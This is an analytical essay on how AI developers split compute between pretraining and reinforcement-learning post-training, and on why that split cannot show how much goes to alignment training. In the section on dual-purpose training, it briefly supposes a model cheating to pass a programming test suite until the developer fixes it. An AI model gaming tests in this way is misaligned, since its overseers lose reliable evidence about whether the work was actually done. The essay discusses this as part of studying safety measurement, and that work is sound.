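Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, went further than xAI, saying that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. Both companies' claims are plausible, but neither company gave the FLOP figures needed to check them. A ratio above 100% is easier to reach with a smaller base model. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. That much RL compute would be 100% of the pretraining compute for V4-Flash and 26% for V4-Pro. Composer 1.5 is specialized for programming, so its ratio may not hold for the large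 general-purpose models that worry safety researchers most.

SemiAnalysis's figure of more than half for Anthropic and OpenAI covers models of that kind, but it also includes experiments, so it can't confirm the claims for Grok 4 or Composer 1.5.

### What the closed laboratories disclose

The most informative recent figure from Anthropic is Kaplan's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026. He added that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

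The split between pretraining and post-training compute is not public. For a model at the ceiling, a post-training share of 10% would mean 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than all of V4-Pro's pretraining, and a share of 50% would mean 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most outsiders estimate the two stages separately, so the correction to public estimates also affects the share. If they have overestimated pretraining and their figure for RL is about right, the true post-training share is higher than they thought.

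Independent evaluators with internal access have not yet filled the gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss. Competitors would want a breakdown of compute by stage, so commercial secrecy is enough to explain why such figures are scarce, whatever they would reveal about alignment.

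OpenAI accepted some of that commercial risk a few weeks later, when its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought it more urgent for developers to establish shared safety measures. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve. These curves show a good deal about pretraining, but, as Kaplan points out, a base model's loss does not depend on the RL that follows.

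### Pretraining is advancing again

The loss in these charts, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a base model predicts text it has not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text:

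loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while newer models have gone below 0.8. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean) and GPT-4 about 40%. OpenAI reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

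Much of the improvement in pretraining loss is very recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, for METR, 2026) plots the loss of OpenAI's 13 released models by date and fits two straight lines. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in five and a half months as it did in the previous three and a quarter years.

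Progress in the earlier period was less even than the first line suggests. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, more than the line shows for the whole period up to February 2026, and then stayed mostly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there is little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. In his reading, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and there was a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

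Some of this pattern could be a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That could hide a real improvement and might make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again.

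In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) proposes that the break itself occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before it released a model known as Spud in about March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI could then apply those improvements and use computing capacity it already had for a series of larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but favors it until someone offers a better one.

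If gw is right, OpenAI's post-training share may have peaked, at least for now. While pretraining was stuck, extra compute was more useful for RL. Once pretraining worked again, OpenAI had reason to give it more compute. But RL compute may have grown just as fast as pretraining compute over the same months.

### Why a falling loss does not reveal the compute

A developer can lower the loss by using more FLOP or by getting more out of each one, through better data, a better architecture or a better training algorithm. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute, which is FLOP multiplied by efficiency. Suppose a developer starts with equal amounts of pretraining and RL, and then reaches a lower loss that needs four times the effective compute. With each stage's original compute set at 1, the share could go in either direction:

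| How the developer reaches the lower loss | Pretraining FLOP | RL FLOP | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the pretraining FLOP | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Four times the FLOP in both stages | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Four times the efficiency | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Eight times the efficiency, half the pretraining FLOP | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |

All four would produce the same point on a loss chart. A flat stretch is just as ambiguous. If OpenAI used better methods between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 to reach the same loss with less pretraining compute, the post-training share would have risen even without any additional RL.

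Efficiency gains have been large enough for this to matter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of publicly known recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could get the same result as in 2019 with about 1/44 of the compute.

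These experiments used about a millionth of the compute of V4-Pro's pretraining, so the exact factors may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han also measured progress with ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because models trained on different data can't be fairly compared by their loss on one fixed text. OpenAI's chart has a version of this problem because its test text is code. A model that has seen more code in pretraining should predict that text better, even if the developer spent no extra compute and the model is no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains.

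Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's figures, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is therefore risky to infer a large rise in pretraining compute from a steep fall in loss. According to gw, OpenAI improved its algorithms and increased its pretraining compute at the same time, in unknown proportions.

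Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show the pretraining compute for 13 models, but readers still couldn't calculate the post-training share unless OpenAI also published how much compute it used to turn each base model into the released version.

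## Why developers spend more on reinforcement learning

RL has grown mainly because developers can add a great deal of capability after pretraining. As a result, some models with almost the same pretraining loss differ greatly in what they can do.

### More capability at the same loss

In December 2026 Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the figures:

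| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although its base model was hardly any better at predicting text. For comparison, the step from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in 2026 was worth 4.7 points. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four and still finished 12 points behind o3. Anthropic's older models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 (not comparable with OpenAI's figures) and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

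*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. Some of that gain comes from sources other than training compute, because o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer and so use more compute to answer each question. Comparing o3 with o1 removes some of this problem. OpenAI says o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher. Other things surely changed between the two models, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of more RL.

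RL was also very cheap to scale up at first. In explaining why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at around $200 million and its post-training at $2 million. It says techniques developed around September 2024 made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At those prices, tripling pretraining adds $400 million and tripling post-training adds $4 million, so any developer would triple post-training first.

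Epoch AI estimates that the same techniques let a developer reach a given level of performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. The developer would then spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Post-training's share of the cost would rise from 1% to 9% because pretraining costs less.

Regulation could raise the share too. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. He expects it to push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive RL, and says some might move next-token prediction into the RL stage. He thinks this would be more dangerous than letting pretraining continue, partly because of some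 early alignment results from Anthropic's larger models. Such a limit would raise the post-training share even if alignment had become no harder.

### An experiment with chess

Equal losses show that RL is a worthwhile use of compute, but not how much of a given compute budget should go to it. To find that out, researchers have to train many models through both pretraining and RL, dividing the compute differently each time. This takes too much compute for anyone to do at frontier scale, but Shen and colleagues did it with chess.

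They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human chess games from Lichess. Each move took four tokens, and the models learned to predict the next token. SFT then taught them to reason by writing out several possible continuations, in moves instead of words, before choosing one. In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles that have a single correct line of play. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 if it missed any.

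For four of the model sizes, between 20 million and 680 million parameters, Shen and colleagues started RL from models with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. They then compared which split between pretraining and RL solved the most puzzles for each total compute budget. On small budgets, the best split put nearly everything into pretraining, because extra RL did not make up for a weak starting point. As the budget grew, the best share for RL also grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

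Every reward in this experiment was for solving a puzzle. There were no human preferences to learn, no harmful requests to refuse, and nothing else that resembled alignment training, but the best RL fraction still rose more than sixfold.

The researchers summarised their results in a joint scaling law, a formula that predicts how many puzzles a model solves at the first attempt from its pretraining and its RL together:

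R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ Cᵣ − 20).

R is the fraction of puzzles solved, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and Cᵣ the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it is higher when the loss is lower. The second term adds a fixed gain, g, for every tenfold increase in RL compute. That gain is larger for models pretrained on more tokens and, to a lesser degree, those with more parameters. A well-pretrained model therefore scores higher at a given amount of RL and also improves faster with more of it.

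Shen and colleagues used the law to predict the results of training runs they had not carried out. They considered 13 model sizes, 260 compute budgets, and about 400 ways of splitting each budget between pretraining and RL. As budgets grew, the best model size increased, and so did the best RL fraction, from about 20% when the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to 28% when the 680-million-parameter model did. Under the law, the RL fraction rises because each further tenfold increase in pretraining lowers the loss by less than the one before, and because the added pretraining tokens make RL more productive.

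The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained mostly on mathematical text. Versions with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and versions trained on more tokens improved faster. This supports the form of the law outside chess, but it doesn't give the best split for a language model.

### Why the law does not reach the frontier

Shen and colleagues warn against using the chess law to choose the RL share for a large developer's budget of 10²⁶ FLOP. Their largest simulated budget was 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred thousand times smaller, and chess has exact scoring and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They also tested how well the law predicts results for a model size left out of the fit. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, the only one that required extrapolating to a larger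 size. That model is only 3.4 times as large as the next one down.

There is a more basic problem with the law's shape. It adds the same gain for every tenfold increase in RL compute, for ever, yet no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues derived it as a straight-line approximation to part of a curve from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. That curve is a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

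R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / Cᵣ)ᴮ).

R₀ is the score before RL, R_max is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited RL, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With B = 1, a model has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. With compute on a log scale, extending a straight line through the first three points would give 132% for the last.

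Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study which RL methods scale well. They combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL, predicted its progress from the early part of training, and found that a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the prediction. ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect score, the highest of the recipes they compared.

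A developer whose model is close to its performance ceiling gains little from more RL on the same tasks and has to raise the ceiling instead. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), letting the model write longer answers raises the ceiling but slows early progress. A larger model also raises it. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute. Longer answers increase post-training's share of compute, but a larger model may reduce it because it needs more pretraining.

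Later work suggests that long-range prediction is even harder. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the sigmoid and the straight line both fit the observed part of training almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in the game Craftax and found that the best results for each budget did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. It argues that there may be no scaling law for arbitrary RL environments. It is still reasonable to guess that the best RL fraction rises with the budget for frontier models, as it did in the chess result, but there is no particular reason to expect the 28% figure to apply to them.

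### How little each rollout teaches

Toby Ord doubts that developers can keep scaling RL for long. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in RL with a pass-or-fail check it gets only one result per rollout, however long the rollout is. That result carries one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, and less at any other success rate. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord considers tasks at the limit of a model's abilities, which might take more than a million tokens of output. He concludes that RL now yields something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and that the gap will widen as models take on longer and more independent work.

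A rough check of his estimate starts with GPT-4o's loss of 0.904, which equals 0.904 / ln 2 ≈ 1.3 bits per token. At that rate, a million tokens of pretraining text provide about 1.3 million bits. RL also takes about 8N FLOPs per token, compared with 6N for pretraining. Pretraining therefore provides about 1.7 million times as much information per FLOP as RL with million-token rollouts, and about 17,000 times as much as RL with 10,000-token rollouts.

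Yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its RL used no more compute than its pretraining, and perhaps far less. Some bits must therefore be more valuable than others. Much of what a model could learn from a web page is which words the writer happened to choose, whereas the result of a test suite is direct evidence of whether the model can program.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare RL with inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions after training. He found that RL compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. He argues that developers could make such increases only because they had started from a very low base, and that they will soon be unable to. For the model in the worked example, which used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10²³ for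 RL, another 10,000-fold increase would require 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of RL, more than 400 times its pretraining compute.

In a published reply, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking for longer, this often seems more efficient than more RL. But Epoch considers the data on RL scaling thin and thinks RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also points out that RL lets models perform some tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, so the two are not always substitutes.

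### Bringing out abilities or adding them

If a base model already has a skill but uses it unreliably, a few bits of feedback may be enough to make it reliable. Building a new skill should take much more feedback. Researchers disagree about whether RL mostly builds new skills or makes existing ones more reliable.

They usually test it with pass@k, the fraction of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set at each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@16 is about 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Suppose that after RL it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises to 50%, a large improvement for anyone who wants an answer at the first attempt. But its pass@16 falls to 50%, because it can no longer solve half of the problems at all.

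According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and others found in 2025 that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions when each model gets many attempts at a problem, and argued that RL mainly makes the base model's likely answers more likely. Yuan and others argued instead that RL combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and others saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and outright failure on others.

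In the chess models, RL reliably raised pass@1, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Additional pretraining could improve pass@16 more than additional RL did. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles. The models learned to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

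If RL only brings out abilities that pretraining put there, its returns run out sooner, and raising the ceiling on performance takes a better base model. Shen and colleagues have a little evidence for this. The smallest model in these comparisons, with 20 million parameters, was the only one they could train long enough to estimate a ceiling. Across ten runs, the ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and it was higher for versions with lower pretraining loss. If RL can also build new abilities, developers have reason to give it a larger share of compute for longer. Whether RL builds new abilities affects how much of it a developer uses, but not how hard the model is to align.

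### Why the share can't separate capability from alignment

A simple model makes the consequence exact. Suppose that a developer has C FLOP to divide between pretraining, Cₚ, and RL, Cᵣ, and that the finished model's performance is

a ln Cₚ + b ln Cᵣ.

Every doubling of pretraining then adds the same amount, set by a, and every doubling of RL adds an amount set by b. Moving one FLOP from pretraining to RL gains b/Cᵣ and loses a/Cₚ. At the best split the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

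Cᵣ / C = b / (a + b).

The best RL fraction depends only on how rewarding the two stages are. There is no term for alignment.

Ord's inefficiency also has no effect on the best split, as long as it is constant. If RL needed k times as much compute for every result, the RL term in performance would become b ln(Cᵣ/k), which equals b ln Cᵣ − b ln k. The developer would lose b ln k however it divided its compute, so the best split would stay the same. Inefficiency lowers the RL fraction only if it gets worse as RL compute grows, as it might if scaling up means moving to longer tasks.

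Epoch AI claims that tripling post-training is at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In this model, that means b is at least as large as a, so the best fraction of compute to use on post-training is 50% or more. The chess law's 28% corresponds to b ≈ 0.39a. A developer that cared only about capability could therefore use as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as xAI said it had for Grok 4.

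Now add alignment training, and suppose that it takes a fixed amount of post-training compute, A, and contributes nothing to performance. The developer sets A aside and divides the rest as before:

post-training share = A/C + (1 − A/C) × b/(a + b).

If the budget is 10²⁶ FLOP (Kaplan's ceiling for most 2026 Claude models), with a = 3 and b = 1, and alignment takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the share of compute spent on post-training is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25 ≈ 26%. If alignment takes ten times as much compute, the share rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 32.5%.

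Suppose instead that alignment still takes 10²⁴ FLOP but developers find better RL environments, which raise b from 1 to 1.4. The best RL fraction rises to 1.4/4.4 ≈ 31.8%, and the share is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.318 = 32.5% again. An outsider who saw the share rise from 26% to 32.5% could not tell which change had caused it. Economists call this an identification problem. Different causes produce identical data, so measuring the share more precisely doesn't help.

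Many other combinations give the same share:

| Return to RL, b (with a = 3) | Alignment compute, A | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 0 | 32.5% |
| 1.4 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 32.5% |
| 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 32.5% |
| 0.33 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 32.5% |

The share of compute spent on post-training sets an upper limit on the share spent on alignment training, because alignment training is part of post-training. For InstructGPT in 2022, alignment training took at most 1.75% of the compute in the final run, which showed that it used little compute. If post-training takes 50% of the compute, alignment training could take anything from none of the compute to half of it. A large post-training share today therefore doesn't show that alignment training uses a lot of compute.

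The post-training share can fall even as alignment requires more compute. Suppose the total compute budget grows from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP while the compute required for alignment doubles from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a = 3 and b = 1, the share drops from 32.5% to 26.5%.

The formula assumes that developers find the best split, but they have little reason to find it exactly. With a = 3 and b = 1 and no alignment cost, the best RL fraction is 25%. Choosing 15% instead would reduce performance only as much as having 3.3% less compute, and choosing 35% would be equivalent to having 2.3% less. Shen and colleagues' chess results were similarly flat, with a range of splits scoring within half a percentage point of the best. Two developers with equally good methods and identical alignment costs could therefore report shares 20 percentage points apart, about three times the difference made by a tenfold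 rise in alignment cost in the example.

Real returns aren't exactly logarithmic. If they followed a sigmoid, b would shrink as RL approached its ceiling, and in the chess law b grows with pretraining. Those changes make the best split depend on the budget, but an outsider still couldn't recover A without knowing how much of the RL the developer would have run anyway to improve capability.

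## How much of post-training is alignment training

The share of compute used for post-training doesn't show how much a developer uses for alignment. When a developer publishes its whole recipe, readers can add up the compute for each stage, but the amount that goes to alignment depends on how they define it. For one well-documented open model, reasonable definitions put alignment at anywhere from 5% to 58% of post-training compute.

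### An open recipe, stage by stage

In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI describe how they post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. They began with SFT on 939,344 example answers. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model towards the better of two answers without needing a separate reward model. They finished with RLVR on about 30,000 prompts. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours each stage ran gives:

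| Stage | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 chip-hours (24%) | 3,200 chip-hours (44%) |
| DPO | 80 chip-hours (10%) | 1,216 chip-hours (17%) |
| RLVR | 520 chip-hours (66%) | 2,880 chip-hours (39%) |

Post-training the larger model took about 7,300 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the 7 million that Meta reports for pretraining it.

The narrowest definition of alignment training covers only the safety examples, which train the model to refuse harmful requests, resist prompts designed to bypass its refusals, and answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. About 111,000 examples, or 12% of the SFT data, were of this kind. If they were of average length, training the larger model on them took about 380 chip-hours, or 5% of its post-training compute.

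A broader definition adds all of DPO, because it trains the model on preferences. An even broader one counts everything except mathematics and programming, which made up about half of the SFT examples. It also includes the half of the RLVR prompts that tested whether the model obeyed explicit constraints, such as a minimum number of words. There is precedent for counting instruction-following as alignment, since OpenAI presented InstructGPT as an alignment result and had trained it mainly to follow instructions.

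| What counts as alignment training | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in SFT | 3% | 5% |
| Those examples and all of DPO | 13% | 22% |
| Everything except mathematics and programming | 55% | 58% |

The last row assumes each RLVR prompt took the same amount of compute. The two models had nearly the same training data and goals, but under the middle definition, alignment's share is much larger for the bigger model. The difference comes from how long each stage took on the chips available.

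Tulu 3 also dates from before developers scaled up RL. In the earlier worked example, SFT took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and RL took 4 × 10²³ with the shorter rollouts. If 12% of that SFT was safety training and all of the RL was for capability, safety training made up 0.18% of post-training compute. With rollouts ten times as long, the same safety training made up 0.018%. Large developers also use RL to train behaviour, so their figures are surely higher.

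The Allen Institute's post-training later did grow in this way. After releasing Olmo 3, the institute continued the best RL run of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 chips, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra run used about 113,000 chip-hours, equal to 4.6 more days on the 1,024 chips used for the original cost estimate, and raises post-training's share from 16% to about 22%. The extra training was for mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general conversation, and one of the largest gains came on a test of following precise instructions. Whether alignment's part of post-training rose or fell depends, once again, on whether instruction-following counts as alignment training.

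### Training with two purposes

Many training steps serve both capabilities and alignment, so better records would not settle how much of post-training is alignment training. Kaplan describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can mix these tasks in one run, where they all change the same parameters.

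Preference training combines several aims within a single example. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated answers on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the researchers chose the answer with the higher average rating in each pair. One answer might win because it was more useful and another because it admitted uncertainty. DPO receives only the winning and losing answers, so the training step has no record of why an answer won.

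When the same training run makes a model both useful and well behaved, it is hard to say how much of the compute went to alignment. Accountants have the same problem with joint costs, where one process yields two products. InstructGPT's RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days. Suppose that making the model useful would have taken 50 by itself, and making it well behaved would have taken 40. Counting only the compute that OpenAI added for good behaviour, alignment used 10, or 17% of the run. Counting what good behaviour would have taken by itself, alignment used 40, or 67%. Dividing the compute equally would be just as arbitrary.

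Neither number is available in practice, since finding either would require retraining the model with one of the aims removed. RLVR can have this problem too. If a model can pass a programming task's test suite by cheating and the developer repairs the suite, the same rollouts make the model both better at programming and more honest.

### Anthropic's 6%

A company can classify whole projects instead of dividing up individual training steps. Anthropic did this in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company wanted to show how outsiders might follow the pace of AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic included compute because it considered it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

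Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company considers this estimate conservative, because it excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs safety classifiers, which check Claude's use for signs of danger. Going by Kaplan's description of RL, the work that improves both could include a good deal of post-training. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't directly measure its whole safety effort.

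Press reports disagree about what a second figure Anthropic gave for the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the AI R&D that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of all AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven work, whatever its purpose. The second reading seems more likely, though the evidence isn't conclusive. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed using such figures to reserve compute for safety and to limit the share available to AI research agents, and such a limit would require measuring the agents' share. Both reports agree on the 6%.

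The 6% is a share of research and development (R&D) compute, not of post-training. Safety research can include experiments whose results never enter a released model, while ordinary RLHF probably counts as dual-purpose work, which the figure excludes. Alignment's share of Claude's post-training could therefore be well above or below 6%. The 6% is also not necessarily small compared with the final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that those took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, although that is a different company and an earlier year.

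The safety share depends as much on the denominator as on what counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposed disclosures with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D, 4% for safeguard classifiers, and most of the rest to serve customers. If the other R&D counts as safety work, safety is 4/68, or 5.9%, of R&D compute, close to Anthropic's figure. If the classifiers also count as safety R&D, the share rises to 8/72, or 11%.

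In a second version of the example, the company slows down. Capabilities R&D falls to 19% of its compute, and other R&D rises to 11%. Safety is now 11/30 of R&D, or 37%. Compute for safety research has grown less than threefold, but safety's share of R&D has grown sixfold because capabilities research has shrunk. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on slowing development, so its own safety share would probably change too. A single week is also a short sample, since a large training run would lower safety's share while it lasted.

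### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI had promised its alignment researchers much more than 6%. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to this problem over the four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. Suppose OpenAI had one unit of compute a year in 2023 and this tripled every year. Over four years it would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. A fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of those years comes to 0.8 units, or 2% of the total. The wording could also mean that the team gets a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four years, which is 0.5% of the total.

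Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI had not fulfilled its compute commitment and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, which made its research increasingly hard to do.

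Refusing those requests lowered alignment's share of OpenAI's compute without making the problem easier. A low share can mean that alignment researchers need little compute, or that they need more and can't get it. Anthropic's 6% is ambiguous in the same way. The company's remark that safety research usually needs less compute fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

### Rules that err towards "capabilities"

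Proposals to limit the compute companies use for improving AI capabilities have forced people to define more carefully which work that includes. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports, verified by outside auditors, that could separate compute used for AI R&D from compute used for safety R&D and for serving customers.

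The most explicit discussion of what counts as capabilities work is Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026). They want a definition under which limiting capabilities compute would slow AI progress even if companies relabelled or adjusted their work to avoid the limit. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if those experts disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

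Westover and Sheffield point out that classifying everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all of these requirements. They make exceptions to let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and to allow outside access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Two of the exceptions are "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the rules prove too hard to apply, they suggest dropping one or both of these exceptions, which could leave a company's records showing no safety research.

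In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than leave work that speeds up progress outside the limit. This makes sense for a limit, since a company could otherwise move its most useful research into whichever category the limit doesn't cover. It also means the safety category leaves out much alignment work by design. Dean and Larsen are equally strict, counting compute as capabilities if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Applied to Tulu 3, their rule would put DPO and most of SFT under capabilities. Little would remain under safety except the safety examples, which are about 5% of the larger model's post-training.

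Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable if the goal is to slow development, because an activity that uses hardly any compute can't offer much room for evasion. But a good deal of alignment work takes little compute and a lot of people's time, which compute records don't measure. For example, a team might spend months deciding how a model should respond to people in a mental health crisis, write a few thousand examples, and train on them in an afternoon.

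Measurement error could be larger than a category this small. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of around 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, and that an outside auditor check the results. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead them. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, the error is tolerable for a category that takes up 64%, but it is larger than the 4% that their hypothetical company uses for other R&D.

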